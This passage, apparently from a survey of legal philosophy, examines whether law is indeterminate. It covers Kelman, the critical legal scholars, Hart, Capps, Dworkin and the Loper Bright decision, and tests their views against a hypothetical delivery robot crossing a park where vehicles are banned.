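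Cohen's claim is logically true, because any finite list of decisions fits more than one rule. But not every rule that fits is plausible. Earlier judges gave reasons for their decisions, and a reading that ignores those reasons will look strained to other lawyers. Still, judges have no settled rule for when to read a precedent broadly or narrowly.

### Time frames and levels of generality

Both techniques apply to the law itself. Mark Kelman, a law professor at Stanford, argued in *Interpretive Construction in the Substantive Criminal Law* (1981) that lawyers make equally important choices when they describe the facts, a step he calls interpretive construction. Once a judge has described what happened in a certain way, one result seems to follow logically, and few readers notice that another description would have led to a different result.

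One such choice is the time frame, since a court can look only at the moment of the crime or also consider what came before and after. It must also decide whether to join events or split them. Suppose a man shoots at one person, misses, and kills a bystander whom he had no reason to expect. He has committed a single intentional murder if the court treats the episode as one event, but an attempted murder and a separate reckless killing if the court splits it.

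Another choice is the level of generality. Kelman points out that a court can treat a defendant as a unique individual or as a typical member of a group, and can describe what he intended in broad or narrow terms. Lawyers can also read a legal text at different levels of generality. The US Constitution requires a president to be at least thirty-five. The critical scholars Girardeau Spann and Gary Peller suggested that a judge could read this as a requirement of maturity, which some younger people would meet.

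Tushnet made a similar argument about rights. According to the LPE Project's *What CLS Meant by the Indeterminacy Thesis*, he held that an abstract right acquires specific content only in a particular social context. Two people who both believe in autonomy may disagree about which arrangements respect it, and a more detailed rule will not remove the disagreement.

### Kelman on the voluntary act

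Criminal law generally punishes people only for voluntary acts. Kelman tests this doctrine on two cases. In *Martin v. State* (1944), police arrested a drunk man at home and took him onto a public highway, where he used loud and profane language. A trial court convicted him of being drunk in public. An Alabama appeals court reversed the conviction because the officers had forced him onto the highway.

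In *People v. Decina* (1956), a driver had an epileptic seizure, lost consciousness and killed four children with his car. He was not acting voluntarily when he hit them. But New York's highest court held that he could be guilty of negligent homicide, because he had chosen to drive knowing that he might have a seizure.

Each decision seems sensible on its own. But the Alabama court looked only at Martin's time on the highway, while the New York court looked back to Decina's decision to drive. If the courts had swapped time frames, the results might have been reversed. Decina did nothing voluntary at the moment of impact. Martin may have chosen to do something that brought the police to his door, such as beating his wife, and so may have chosen to risk ending up drunk in public.

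Kelman argues that foreseeability does not distinguish Decina's case from Martin's, because a fit at the wheel is almost certainly less likely than a trip outdoors with the police after behaviour that attracts them. He also cites a Georgia case in which a deputy sheriff brought a man into public in response to a subpoena. The man could easily foresee this, but the court still acquitted him of public drunkenness. The greater seriousness of deaths does not explain the difference either, since the lower penalty for drunkenness already reflects it.

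This is good evidence that the courts left out a step, but weaker evidence that the law allowed either result. In a footnote, Kelman accepts that *Martin* may be about the police, who were perhaps too involved in the offence for the conviction to stand. Or the law's aim may simply have been for Martin to obey the officers, even if this put him on the highway. These are legal reasons and neither applies to Decina, so a better opinion in *Martin* might have reconciled the two cases.

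Other scholars have accepted Kelman's method more readily than his conclusion. *Nine Takes on Indeterminacy* attributes the article's influence to his skill in arguing both sides and to the patterns he found, which made it seem possible to produce such arguments almost by formula. *Reconsidering the Relationship among Voluntary Acts, Strict Liability, and Negligence* borrows his approach but denies that criminal law is radically indeterminate.

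### Opposed visions inside one doctrine

Critical scholars also tried to explain why the law contains so many opposed arguments. They thought lawyers hold conflicting ideas about how people should live together and have built both sides into the law. In "Form and Substance in Private Law Adjudication" (1976), Kennedy called the two sides individualism and altruism. He argued that people who favour clear rules tend to use individualist arguments, while people who favour flexible standards tend to use altruist ones.

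Roberto Unger, a Brazilian legal theorist at Harvard, applied this idea to contract law in "The Critical Legal Studies Movement" (1983). One principle leaves people free to choose whom they deal with and on what terms. Counter-principles stop this freedom from damaging communal life and from producing grossly unfair bargains. Lawyers usually treat the counter-principles as exceptions, but Unger thought they could equally well organise the whole field. He wanted scholars to develop them and called this project deviationist doctrine.

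Kelman found a similar conflict in criminal law, which generally assumes that people choose their actions but excuses some actions because of duress, insanity or provocation. He thought that judges often avoid confronting the conflict through their choice of time frame, meaning how much of the defendant's past they consider. In *United States v. Moore* (1973), Judge Skelly Wright argued in dissent that courts should not convict addicts of possessing drugs, because addicts cannot help it. He declined to consider their earlier decision to start. Kelman admits he is guessing, but he suspects that Wright believed poverty and social pressure had caused that decision too, and left it out to avoid an openly political argument.

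Opposed ideals do not by themselves make a doctrine indeterminate. A legislature can compromise between freedom and fairness by giving buyers fourteen days to cancel a sale, and courts can apply that deadline without a theory of society. Dworkin similarly replied that principles can compete without contradicting each other. The conflict matters most when judges have to use a doctrine's purpose to decide what it covers.

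### Two opinions on the delivery robot

All of these techniques can be used on the park ordinance. Suppose the delivery robot crossed the park once and harmed nobody, and the city fined its owner. Here are two opinions on the fine, with letters marking the moves in each argument.

> The ordinance bans "vehicles" without defining the word. Courts read penal laws strictly, so that nobody pays a fine for conduct the words do not clearly cover (a). In the wheelchair case, the court held that a slow machine that endangers nobody is not a vehicle. The e-scooter case was about a machine fast enough to injure a pedestrian, and the court did not rule on slower ones (b). The city charged the owner over a single crossing, in which the robot moved at walking pace and disturbed no one (c). The robot did only what a pedestrian carrying a parcel may do (d). People may use a public park as they please unless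 they harm others (e). We set aside the fine.

> The ordinance bans "vehicles" to keep the park quiet and walkers safe. Courts read safety laws generously, so that the laws achieve their purpose (a). In the e-scooter case, the court kept out a motorised machine that a business had put on the paths for profit. In the wheelchair case, the court made an exception for a person who could not otherwise enjoy the park, and it decided nothing about machines that carry goods (b). The owner chose this route in advance because it was quicker, and has every reason to choose it again (c). If every delivery machine came through, the paths would be neither quiet nor safe (d). The park belongs to the people who walk in it, and a business may not make them bear the risks of its trade (e). We uphold the fine.

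| Move | To set aside the fine | To uphold the fine |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Rule or counter-rule | Read penal laws strictly | Read safety laws generously |
| (b) Reading of the precedents | Wheelchair case broad, e-scooter case narrow | E-scooter case broad, wheelchair case narrow |
| (c) Time frame | The minutes of the crossing | The planning before it and the crossings to come |
| (d) Level of generality | This robot | Delivery machines as a class |
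| (e) Political vision | Freedom to act unless it harms others | A shared space that business must respect |

Both judges rely on the same ordinance and precedents and use methods that lawyers would recognise. Their reading of the precedents affects the outcome most, since either version of (b) nearly decides the case. The other moves make that reading seem natural. For example, a judge who already thinks of the park as a refuge from business has a reason to consider delivery machines as a class, and then to read the e-scooter case as a ruling about commerce.

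The two opinions show that a lawyer could respectably defend either result. They do not show that the two are equally good, so they do not refute Dworkin, who expected competent judges to disagree. The facts were also chosen to make the case hard, so we cannot infer from the example how common such cases are.

### Why judges feel bound

Kennedy (1986) acknowledges that writing an opinion like these does not always feel like making a free choice. In *Freedom and Constraint in Adjudication*, he imagines being a judge who wants one result when the law seems to require another. Striking bus drivers lie down in the street to stop replacements from taking the buses out, and the company asks for a court order against them. The judge sympathises with the strikers and looks for a legal argument in their favour. He may find one after enough work, or he may run out of time or ideas, in which case the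 law will feel like a real obstacle.

Kennedy thought that any theory of legal interpretation must account for this experience of being both free and bound, according to *The Misplaced Role of Phenomenology in Duncan Kennedy's Theory of Legal Interpretation* (Hogan, 2015). *A constitutional judge at work* (Ribeiro, 2024) uses Kennedy's approach to describe the same experience in a constitutional judge.

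A judge's feeling of being bound by the law fits either theory. Someone who believes in right answers can say that the judge feels bound because he is. Kennedy can reply that the feeling depends partly on how hard the judge has tried, so the judge cannot know in advance whether further work would remove it. In a shorter version of the essay, Kennedy accepted that judges do apply rules but wrote that this is "never something that has to happen".

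### Predictable results without determinate law

Lawyers often predict the results of cases accurately, though one might expect those results to look random if the law settled so little. Singer answered that a judge's choices can follow a pattern even if the legal arguments do not require them. Someone who knows the court, the customs of the community, the judge's role and her ideology may be able to predict what she will do. David Kairys, another critical scholar, attributed much of the regularity to judges' similar backgrounds and training.

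Suppose every judge in the city dislikes delivery robots. A local lawyer could then confidently predict that the robot's owner will lose, even if the ordinance supports both answers. Robert Gordon, a historian in the movement, added that such patterns can change. The same rules could have produced the opposite results, and might still do so after a political shift.

Anthony D'Amato, a law professor who called himself a radical deconstructionist, believed that lawyers must be able to predict what judges will probably do, since otherwise there would be chaos (quoted in Hegland). But he denied that any case is easy, even that of a driver at a red light (D'Amato 1991).

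Singer is right that results can be predictable without being legally required, but it is harder to show that this explains most of the regularity we see. Solum objects that a judge's ideology may lead her to accept certain doctrines, which then lead her to a result, in which case the doctrines still matter. A critic might reply that judges ignore the rules and invent justifications afterwards. But judges surely pay attention to the rules at least sometimes, especially when they have no stake in the outcome. A critic might instead propose an unconscious process that produces the same effect, but Solum found that nobody had worked one out in any detail.

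Dalton thought the conflicts that make legal doctrine indeterminate also run through the rest of our culture. If so, culture should be as indeterminate as doctrine, and shared values cannot explain why lawyers predict outcomes so well. She admitted that some other explanation was needed.

The argument also depends on what counts as law. Tushnet, drawing on Wittgenstein, pointed out that no rule can fully specify how it should be applied, so even our expectations about easy cases rest on social convention. Solum agrees but does not think this matters much. A signpost carries no written instruction to follow the pointed end, but a traveller who goes the other way has still misread it. If accepted methods of interpretation count as part of the law, much of the regularity that critics attribute to convention comes from the law itself. A judge's dislike of robots would not count as part of the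 law, because no lawyer could cite it as a reason.

### Solum's easy cases

Solum argues that a single easy case refutes the strong version of the thesis, which holds that the law permits any result in any case. His example is that the first paragraph of his article does not slander the novelist Gore Vidal, so Vidal would have to lose if he sued over it. The Legal Theory Lexicon adds the example of Ben, who does not violate the Sherman Antitrust Act by spending an afternoon at the beach reading and talking with friends.

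Adding facts, such as a conversation in which Ben agrees to fix prices, doesn't help the critic, because it changes the case, and if the law were radically indeterminate the extra facts would be unnecessary. Rereading the rule about the president's age as a rule about maturity doesn't help either. As Solum points out, that reading might let a precocious candidate of thirty-four take office, but it would still exclude an immature child of eleven.

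Kelman argued that easy cases also involve the choices he described. A shoplifter's guilt may look obvious only because the court does not ask what led him to steal. Solum would reply that a result is legally acceptable only if the legal profession would recognise an argument for it. The profession's sense of what counts as an argument may itself be political, as a critic might answer, but its standards still rule out some results. A lawyer who tried to adapt the first park opinion to a ten-tonne delivery van could not plausibly argue that the van is not a "vehicle".

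Several critical scholars retreated to weaker claims. Kairys held that the law rarely settles "important or difficult" issues. Solum calls this circular if a difficult issue is one the law does not settle. If an important issue is one that greatly affects people's lives, the claim is false, because much of the law governing everyday business is clear. Tushnet suggested that the indeterminacy thesis covers any case a lawyer finds worth pursuing. But lawyers also pursue cases they are certain to win, and defendants resist them to gain time.

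Gordon's version, that a political shift could reverse any pattern of results, has more force. It is trivial if it means only that we can imagine the law being applied differently, but it matters if a realistic change in politics would change the result. Solum accepts that this happens, though he thinks many easy cases would be decided the same way after any such change.

The weaker claim that most litigated cases are underdetermined seems to hold up quite well. The Legal Theory Lexicon suggests that this may be so because parties usually have little reason to pay for a trial when the law clearly settles who will win. The same selection continues on appeal and when professors choose cases to teach. Kelman defended his choice of examples by saying that he had used nearly every issue he taught from a standard casebook. But editors often choose cases precisely because students can argue both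 sides, so his sample probably exaggerates how unsettled criminal law is.

A claim limited to litigated cases does not support the movement's radical conclusion. Critical scholars argued that law looks neutral but hides and reinforces domination, and that its apparent power to determine results helps hide this. If the law leaves only some cases open, judges may still be following it in the rest. Solum adds that radical indeterminacy would undermine the movement's own projects. Unger, for example, wanted reformers to start from existing doctrine and transform it, but there is little point in improving a doctrine that has no effect on results.

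### Kress's critique and Tushnet's reply

Kenneth Kress, an American legal philosopher, argued in "Legal Indeterminacy" (1989) that easy cases are so common that the law is at most moderately indeterminate. He also argued that moderate indeterminacy need not make the law illegitimate, because the usual grounds for a duty to obey the law, such as consent and fair play, are compatible with some unsettled cases. For example, players who agree to a game's rules still have reason to follow them even if the referee sometimes has to make a judgment call.

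Tushnet replied in "Defending the Indeterminacy Thesis" (1996) that a case may look easy because nobody has yet had the time, money or motive to build the other side's argument. If so, the number of easy cases partly reflects where lawyers have spent their effort, and Kress cannot simply infer from it how determinate the law is. *Indeterminacy and Good Faith Politics and Legitimacy* identifies Tushnet's work on advocacy as one of three important moments in the debate.

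In the dispute over the 2010 American health-care law, a well-funded campaign helped turn a legal question that many experts considered easy into a hard one. Opponents argued that Congress could not use its power over commerce to make people buy insurance. Many constitutional scholars thought the argument was very weak, but five Supreme Court justices accepted it two years later. The Court still upheld the requirement as a tax.

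But it does not follow that enough effort could do this to every case. A rich company could hire the best lawyers in the country and still have no respectable argument that its delivery van is not a vehicle. Tushnet could reply that the lawyers had not tried hard enough, but if he always gave that answer, no failure would count against his thesis.

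## The view that law runs out only in some cases

Most legal philosophers think the law settles a great many cases but leaves some open. H. L. A. Hart gave the best-known account of why.

### Hart's core and edge

Hart (1958), in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, argued that a general word such as "vehicle" has a core of settled meaning, which includes cars, surrounded by a "penumbra" of debatable cases, such as roller skates and toy cars. When a rule uses such a word, nobody can deduce from the rule alone whether it covers a case in the penumbra.

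In *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart called this feature open texture and gave two reasons for it: lawmakers cannot foresee every combination of facts, and their aims are therefore partly unsettled. People who ban vehicles from a park have decided that quiet matters more than drivers' convenience, but they never considered whether it matters more than a child's pleasure in an electric toy car. Someone has to choose when that case arises. Hart did not think lawmakers should try to settle every case in advance, because they would settle some of them badly.

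Hart thought a judge has discretion when it is unclear whether a rule applies, but that she should still have general reasons for her decision and act as a conscientious legislator would, which includes relying on her own beliefs and values.

Lon Fuller, a Harvard law professor, objected in 1958 that even the core depends on more than the meaning of a word. In his example, some veterans want to put a working military truck on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is clearly a vehicle, but it's unclear whether the ban on vehicles applies. The example is a good reason to consider a rule's purpose in every case, but the core still exists, because nobody doubts that the ban covers a van making deliveries.

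In a 1977 lecture, published as *American Jurisprudence Through English Eyes*, Hart argued that judges sometimes apply existing law and sometimes make it. He thought two more extreme views were illusions, though lawyers could learn from each. The first, which he called the nightmare, is that judges always make law and never really apply it. The second, the noble dream, is that existing law has an answer even when no rule settles the case. Hart called Dworkin the noblest dreamer of all. He associated the nightmare with the older legal realists, but it also describes radical indeterminacy fairly well.

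### What did the coin-tossing judge do wrong?

Capps rejects this middle position, although he shares Hart's premise that law is a social practice. He argues that American law directs the judge to one outcome in all or nearly all cases. His claim covers who wins but not what remedy the winner gets.

Capps begins with judges who tossed coins. In 2007 the Supreme Court of Virginia removed a judge from office, partly because he had used a coin to settle a dispute over a child's Christmas visits. If the law sometimes runs out, Capps asks, what legal duty does a judge break by tossing a coin in such a case?

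Joseph Raz, a legal philosopher and former student of Hart, held that the judge must still choose the morally best outcome. Timothy Endicott, also a legal philosopher, thinks judicial discipline requires the judge never to stop looking for the parties' rights. Capps replies to both that if the duty leads to an outcome, so does the law, because the duty is part of the law. If the duty doesn't lead to an outcome, it can't explain why it was wrong for the judge to flip a coin.

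This reply overlooks that the law could govern how a judge decides, by requiring her to consider the arguments, form a view and give her reasons. That requirement would rule out deciding by coin, weighted coin or trial by combat, which Capps raises as a problem for narrower rules. But two judges could both meet it and reach opposite rulings without either making a legal mistake.

Like Dworkin, Capps relies on judges' own statements that the law required their decisions. He thinks it is simpler to believe judges than to suppose that they are all insincere or confused. But judges have a motive to say this, because the losing party wants to hear that the law required the result.

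### Permissive rules and balancing tests

Capps then considers features of law that supposedly make it run out, such as rules that only say what a court "may" do. One federal rule lets an appeal court correct a plain error that a defendant's lawyer failed to raise at trial, so it seems lawful either to correct the error or to leave it. Capps replies that legal officials, unlike mafia bosses, must use whatever discretion they have for the common good. He calls this duty the Public Trust Rule and counts it as law. The Supreme Court has also narrowed the choice by requiring courts to correct the error if it seriously affects the fairness, integrity or public reputation of the proceedings, and forbidding them to correct it otherwise.

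However, Hart's conscientious legislator would also aim at the common good, so the disagreement is mostly about whether to call her duty legal or moral. Capps admits that winning the argument may look like an "empty victory". He adds that laws rarely grant judges discretion explicitly.

The Public Trust Rule also requires the judge to weigh different values against each other, as many legal tests do. American courts, for example, weigh a burden on voting against the government's reasons for imposing it. Suppose polling stations have always been open from 6 a.m. to 10 p.m., and a short-staffed local government wants to close them earlier. Closing at 9 p.m. is clearly lawful, and closing at 6.01 a.m. is clearly not. For some closing times in between, neither the burden on voting nor the staff shortage seems to outweigh the other.

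Capps defends epistemicism, the view that the balance tips at some exact minute even though nobody can know which. This is hard to believe, but he argues that the alternative is worse, because a zone of undecided cases in the middle would have two sharp edges instead of one. Blurring those edges with further zones would produce four edges, then eight.

A critic can answer with the small-improvement argument. Suppose a judge cannot rank the burden and the benefit when the polls close at noon. If they were exactly equal, one more minute of voting should make one greater than the other. Yet she would be just as unable to rank them at 12.01, which suggests that they were not equal. Capps can say that she merely doesn't know which is greater, but that requires a measure that can compare voting rights and staffing problems to the minute. He suggests several, including a single underlying value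 and a formula that combines many, but doesn't fully defend any of them. He is right that everyone needs some way to compare values, because everyone agrees that one minute of voting is too little. But a rough measure is enough for that, and it leaves close cases open.

### Vague and ambiguous words

Capps treats vagueness in the same way. He imagines an ordinance that bans yellow houses, and a row of twenty-one houses numbered 580 to 600 by the wavelength, in nanometres, of the light their paint reflects. House 580 is yellow and House 600 is orange. Hart would say that the houses near the middle fall within the open texture of "yellow". Capps, following the philosopher Timothy Williamson, suggests that there is a last yellow house. Nobody can identify it, because the meaning of "yellow" depends on how a great many people are disposed to use the word, and nobody knows all their dispositions.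 Dworkin had tried to handle vague words with rules of interpretation, but Capps denies that vagueness creates any gap.

Even if this is right, the hidden line may not matter to a judge. Suppose the last yellow house is 590. The ban's purpose gives no reason to treat House 591 differently, and a judge who does not know where the line is has no obvious reason to prefer her guess about it to a decision based on that purpose. Capps would answer that she has a duty to estimate the line because it is the law's actual boundary.

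Ambiguity is different, because an ambiguous phrase has two or more meanings. Some scholars argue that only the author's intention can settle which one applies, and that Congress, as a body of hundreds of people, intends nothing except to pass the text. Capps replies that this argument would leave the law without an answer even where everyone knows which reading is right. For example, a federal law punishes anyone who flogs, beats or wounds "any of the crew" of certain ships, and its grammar also allows a reading that forbids flogging the ship. He says lawyers can choose between meanings because they read a statute as though one person had written it and ask what that imaginary author probably meant.

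The imaginary author is useful for obvious cases, but she has no thoughts beyond those the evidence supports. If the evidence is thin, the question of what she meant may have no answer, just as there is no answer to what David Copperfield's blood type was. Judges also have to decide what sort of person she is, and Capps notes that some scholars assume she is reasonable while others do not. He concedes a gap in the law only if the evidence for the rival readings is exactly equal, but judges who imagine different authors will weigh the same evidence differently.

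### Silence and contradiction

A statute can also omit something it seems to need. Under one drug law, a person runs a "continuing criminal enterprise" if certain conditions hold, but the law doesn't specify that nobody else does. Capps points out that people often say "if" when they mean "only if", and that courts understand Congress the same way. He thinks that if Congress made a contract voidable whenever the contractor "bliks" but forgot to define the word, it would have made no law on the point, so the contractor would win.

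Llewellyn's opposed maxims are harder, because no statute sets how much weight each one gets. Capps compares a judge who weighs them to a listener in ordinary conversation, who combines conflicting clues and usually understands the speaker within a fraction of a second. But a listener who is unsure can ask the speaker, and judges have disagreed about some of these maxims for generations.

Contradictions seem to cause the opposite problem, too much law. Many disappear when people read the law sensibly. A museum's ban on "cats, dogs and other animals", for example, does not exclude its human guards. For real conflicts, lawyers have priority rules, such as that federal law prevails over state law and a later federal statute over an earlier one. If a contradiction remained after sensible reading and priority rules, Capps would again have the judge serve the common good.

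Like Dworkin, Capps thinks critical scholars such as Kennedy mistook tensions in the law for contradictions. But a judge still has to weigh principles that are in tension, so Capps's answer depends on how well he explains how to do so.

### Tiebreakers and educated guesses

Capps also relies on burdens of persuasion, so he does not need to win all these arguments. By default, the party who asks a court to do something has to show that its position is right. If neither reading of a law is better, that party has failed and the other side wins. The same default applies if it is unclear who has the burden. Capps therefore thinks the law supplies an outcome however many gaps its other rules contain.

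Other scholars who take such tiebreakers seriously, including William Baude and Stephen Sachs, deny that tiebreakers close every gap. In Capps's own example of the yellow houses, who wins can depend on a philosophical question about borderline cases. If it is neither true nor false that a borderline house is yellow, the government cannot prove its case and the owner wins. But some philosophers hold that such a statement is both true and false, and on that view the government can prove its case and the owner loses.

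Uncertainty is the last source of indeterminacy that Capps considers. He compares a judge who has to make an educated guess to a cook who cuts two tablespoons of butter by eye. The cook can't find the exact place to cut, but she has more to go on than chance, and so does an experienced judge. The comparison is weaker as an account of how the judge acquired her skill. A cook can weigh the butter afterwards and learn from her mistake, but a judge can compare her answer only with what other judges think.

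Capps tentatively concludes that none of these features makes the law run out. He is more confident that how far the law runs out depends on hard questions about law, language and value, and that the scholars who say it runs out have not worked through them. He makes a good case for this second conclusion. But the same questions cast doubt on the first, because his defence of it relies on epistemicism about values and about words, and philosophers dispute both.

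### *Loper Bright* and the best reading

The US Supreme Court took up the same dispute in *Loper Bright*. Since its *Chevron* decision in 1984, courts had deferred to a government agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. More than 18,000 federal court opinions had cited *Chevron*, according to The Regulatory Review's *The End of the Chevron Era* (2024).

The case concerned a fisheries agency's rule that some herring boats carry observers and pay for them, at up to $710 a day. The statute provided for industry-funded observers in certain other fisheries but did not mention payment for those on herring boats. Two of the three appeal judges in Washington found the statute unclear and deferred to the agency. The third thought Congress's silence plainly denied the agency this power. An appeal court in Boston also ruled for the agency, relying partly on a general norm that businesses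 pay the costs of complying with the law.

The U.S. Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in a majority opinion by Chief Justice John Roberts. Roberts acknowledged that the best meaning of a statute is not always easy to find, and he quoted James Madison's remark that all new laws are "more or less obscure and equivocal" until a series of discussions and court decisions settles their meaning. That remark fits either theory, because a court could settle a meaning by discovering it or by choosing it. The Court said that statutes have a best meaning, but it did not identify the best meaning of this one or decide whether the herring fishermen had to pay, because it had agreed to hear only the question about *Chevron*.

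Kagan replied in her dissent, as the Cato Institute quotes her, that a phrase may have several reasonable readings and that "Congress has not chosen among them." One of her examples is a law that calls for "substantial restoration of the natural quiet" in Grand Canyon National Park without specifying how much noise from sightseeing aircraft is compatible with that quiet, or for how many hours a day. She thinks Congress would usually want an expert agency to decide such questions. In 2019 she had written for a majority of the Court that the law sometimes runs out in this way. That case concerned agencies' readings of their own regulations, and *Loper Bright* did not overrule it.

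The two sides disagree less than their language suggests. The majority accepts that a statute may give an agency discretion, for example with the word "appropriate" or "reasonable". The best reading of such a statute is that the agency may choose, within limits. Kagan reads many more statutes as giving this discretion than Roberts does.

Showalter (2025), in *The Supreme Court Versus the Construction Zone*, welcomes the decision and distinguishes two meanings of "the law has run out." The first is that a judge can no longer apply the law, as when a printer runs out of ink. The second is that a judge could still apply the law but should turn to policy because reasonable people disagree about what it requires. He finds the second unjustified, since nobody tells a jury to consider policy whenever the evidence is open to dispute.

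He argues against the first idea by citing *Corner Post*, which the Court decided three days after *Loper Bright*. A convenience store wanted to challenge a Federal Reserve rule on debit-card fees that was older than the store. The law gave it six years to sue from when its claim "accrues". Justice Kagan had remarked at the hearing that the text did not offer much to look at. The majority nevertheless examined old dictionaries, earlier cases and neighbouring statutes, and concluded, over the dissent of three justices, that the six years began when the rule first harmed the store.

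Showalter also cites the law professor Gary Lawson, who points out that how often the law runs out depends on the standard of proof. Nearly every important question is open if a reading must be correct beyond any conceivable doubt, but only exact ties are open if it just has to be better than its rivals. *Corner Post* is weaker support for Showalter's argument, because it shows that lawyers had plenty of legal arguments left, which the critical legal scholars would not deny.

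### A rule about who decides

A court's commitment to finding the best reading might not depend on whether one exists. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations*, the Court based its holding on the Administrative Procedure Act, which it read as requiring judges to exercise independent judgment. That requirement concerns who decides, and a judge can meet it by making up her own mind even if the legal materials support two answers equally well.

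An analysis from the Cato Institute argues, to the contrary, that the majority's reasoning depended on there always being a single best reading. This account of the opinion is plausible because, if some statutes had no best reading, the majority would have needed another reason to give the remaining choice to judges instead of agencies. But the majority's reliance on this premise does not show that it is true, since the Court's authority over what American judges must do gives it no special authority over whether a vague word has a hidden boundary.

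Its commitment could still make the law more determinate. If law is a social practice, as Hart and Capps both think, judges can change it by changing their practice. If they all came to accept that they must adopt a reading that is even slightly better, and agreed on what makes a reading better, questions they once treated as open would have answers. But they do not agree on what makes a reading better, and *Loper Bright* did not settle it.

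### The robot at the edge

On Hart's view, a van is in the core of the park ordinance and the delivery robot is in the penumbra. The wheelchair and e-scooter rulings have narrowed the penumbra but do not settle the robot's case. If no other legal material settles it, there is no answer yet to whether the robot may cross, and a court that hears the case will have to supply one. The court might weigh the minutes saved against the risk to walkers, as a careful city council would. If it then fines the owner, it will be applying a rule it made after the robot crossed. Dworkin thought this unfair, but Hart replied that when the law is open, nobody can have relied on a clear rule.

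Capps would say that the question already has an answer. A judge should imagine that one person wrote the ordinance, with quiet and safety in mind, and ask whether that person meant to exclude a slow, quiet machine. The preamble gives her some reason to think the person did not. The city would have to prove a violation before it could collect a fine, so it would lose if the evidence were exactly balanced.

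If the owner instead sued first, asking a court to declare that the robot may use the park, Capps's default rule would put the burden on the owner, who would lose on the same balanced evidence. The tiebreaker lets each judge decide the case, but the result depends on who sued. The agent at the park gate is not in court and nobody has a burden, so if the evidence really is balanced, the agent cannot use Capps's tiebreaker to decide whether the robot may cross.

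## Whether Hercules can find one best answer in conflicting law

Dworkin thought a hard case has a right answer because one theory fits and justifies the legal record better than its rivals, and Hercules could work out which. He did not rely, as Capps does, on hidden boundaries or burdens of persuasion. The critical scholars found opposed principles throughout the legal record. If the opposition goes deep enough, Hercules might read every statute and case and still find no best theory.

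### Altman's patchwork

The philosopher Andrew Altman pressed this argument against Dworkin in "Legal Realism, Critical Legal Studies, and Dworkin" (1986). The older legal realists had pointed out that judges can often choose between conflicting rules. Dworkin's answer was that the principles behind the rules might tell a judge which one to apply. The critical scholars, as Altman presents them, reply that the principles conflict too, because each side in a political struggle wins some of the time and gets its ideals into the law. In contract law, for example, some decisions hold people to whatever they signed, while others release them from grossly unfair bargains.

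Hercules could try to include both ideals in one theory, but he would need a further principle to decide when each prevails, and the critics deny that the record contains one. The boundary between the two ideals may only mark where one party lacked the votes to go further. Unger thought it would be strange if a single coherent moral theory matched much of any branch of law, since so many people with opposed aims had written that law.

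The legal philosopher Waldron (2025), in *Back to Principles*, compares the law to a midden, or rubbish heap, to which last year's liberals, last century's conservatives, the feminists of the 1970s and the religious campaigners of the 1870s have contributed. A judge who draws principles from the whole heap cannot expect to like all of them. In the *Dred Scott* case, before the American Civil War, Chief Justice Taney used principles drawn from existing law to deny citizenship to Black Americans. Waldron finds those principles appalling but thinks the law of the time contained enough to support them.

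The law's history does not prove that the law is incoherent. Political opponents can agree on consistent rules through bargaining, and a later reader may find a good reason for a boundary that nobody chose on principle. But as Waldron notes, Dworkin conceded that the way law is made does not guarantee that a coherent interpretation exists. An interpreter has to look for one to find out.

### Competition and contradiction

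In *Law's Empire*, Dworkin distinguished principles that compete from principles that contradict each other. For example, the principle that careless people should pay for the harm they cause competes with the principle that people should not face ruin for a moment's inattention. The two favour different results when a small mistake causes enormous damage, but a sensible person can accept both and would expect the law to make room for both.

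Real incoherence would look more like what Dworkin called a checkerboard law. He imagined a legislature that settles a dispute over abortion by forbidding it for women born in even years and allowing it for women born in odd ones. Each side gets half of what it wants, but neither holds a principle that justifies treating the two groups of women differently. Contract law is not obviously like this. Hercules might find that courts usually enforce a harsh bargain but refuse when one party exploited the other's desperation, a distinction that people on both sides could defend.

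Dworkin also thought that showing a contradictory account fits the law is easy and proves little, because a coherent account may fit it just as well. Before claiming that no coherent account exists, a critic has to try to build one, as Hercules would, and fail. Kelman's contrast between the drunk man on the highway and the epileptic driver is vulnerable to this reply, because a limit on what the police may do could reconcile the two decisions.

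Dworkin is right that principles can conflict without contradicting each other, but judges still have to weigh them. *Riggs v. Palmer*, the case of the murdering heir, was hard because the judges disagreed about whether the maxim against profiting from wrongdoing outweighed the principle that courts should apply a statute as the legislature wrote it. Waldron, who credits the point to the legal philosopher Michael Moore, observes that the case would have been easy if nobody had mentioned principles.

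The maxim has no official wording either, so lawyers disagree about how far it extends and how much weight it should carry. Legislatures that later tried to write it into statutes had to decide, for instance, whether it should disinherit a woman who killed a violent husband. Waldron suspects that the maxim would have looked much less clear if such a case had come first.

Dworkin could answer that everyone has competing principles and that weighing them does not make a person incoherent. But a person's principles belong to one outlook, and she may be able to use her other beliefs to decide which should give way. The law's principles come from people with opposed outlooks, so readers who look to the rest of the law for guidance may still weigh those principles differently.

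Dworkin also puts a burden on his critics that they can never finish meeting. However often they fail to reconcile two lines of cases, he can say that Hercules would have succeeded. Tushnet's claim that enough effort can make an easy case hard has a similar weakness, because whenever a case stays easy, he can say that more effort would have made it hard.

### Too few theories or too many

Waldron (2006), in *Did Dworkin Ever Answer the Crits?*, partly defends Dworkin. He argues that the critics push Dworkin towards a constructivist view of the law's background principles. On this view, it is enough that a sufficiently resourceful interpreter could make the law coherent, so Hercules does not have to discover an existing coherence. This helps with the objection that the law has disorderly origins.

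Waldron thinks the constructivist defence causes trouble elsewhere in Dworkin's theory. Law as integrity holds that judges have a moral duty to make coherent sense of the law they have inherited. Insisting on this duty makes the defence harder to use, but weakening it leaves Dworkin with no answer to pragmatists, who think judges should do whatever is best for the future and need not respect past decisions for their own sake.

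The test of fit could create such a dilemma. If Hercules must account for nearly every past decision, including those his political opponents won, every theory he tries may fail if the law really is a patchwork. If he can instead dismiss many decisions as mistakes, he will find a theory that passes, but other theories may pass too. He will also have to explain why he should follow the rest of the past if he may discard so much of it.

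Keating (1993), in *Fidelity to Pre-existing Law and the Legitimacy of Legal Decision*, objects to the picture of law as a seamless web of moral principle because lawyers can build several equally good theories from the same legal materials. He requires only that legal reasons be decisive in ranking the parties' claims, not that answers be provably correct. But if several theories are equally good, he argues, judges must rely on something besides existing law, and they need to explain why citizens in a democracy should accept that.

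In *Back to Principles*, Waldron adapts a passage from his earlier chapter to make a similar point about lawyers in court. A lawsuit has a lawyer on each side, whereas philosophers usually picture Hercules working alone. Each lawyer can build a principled argument that satisfies her, and one lawyer's success may not prevent the other's. Waldron thinks that without at least a reasonable prospect of a single coherent result, Dworkin's method just reproduces the indeterminacy that lawyers already face.

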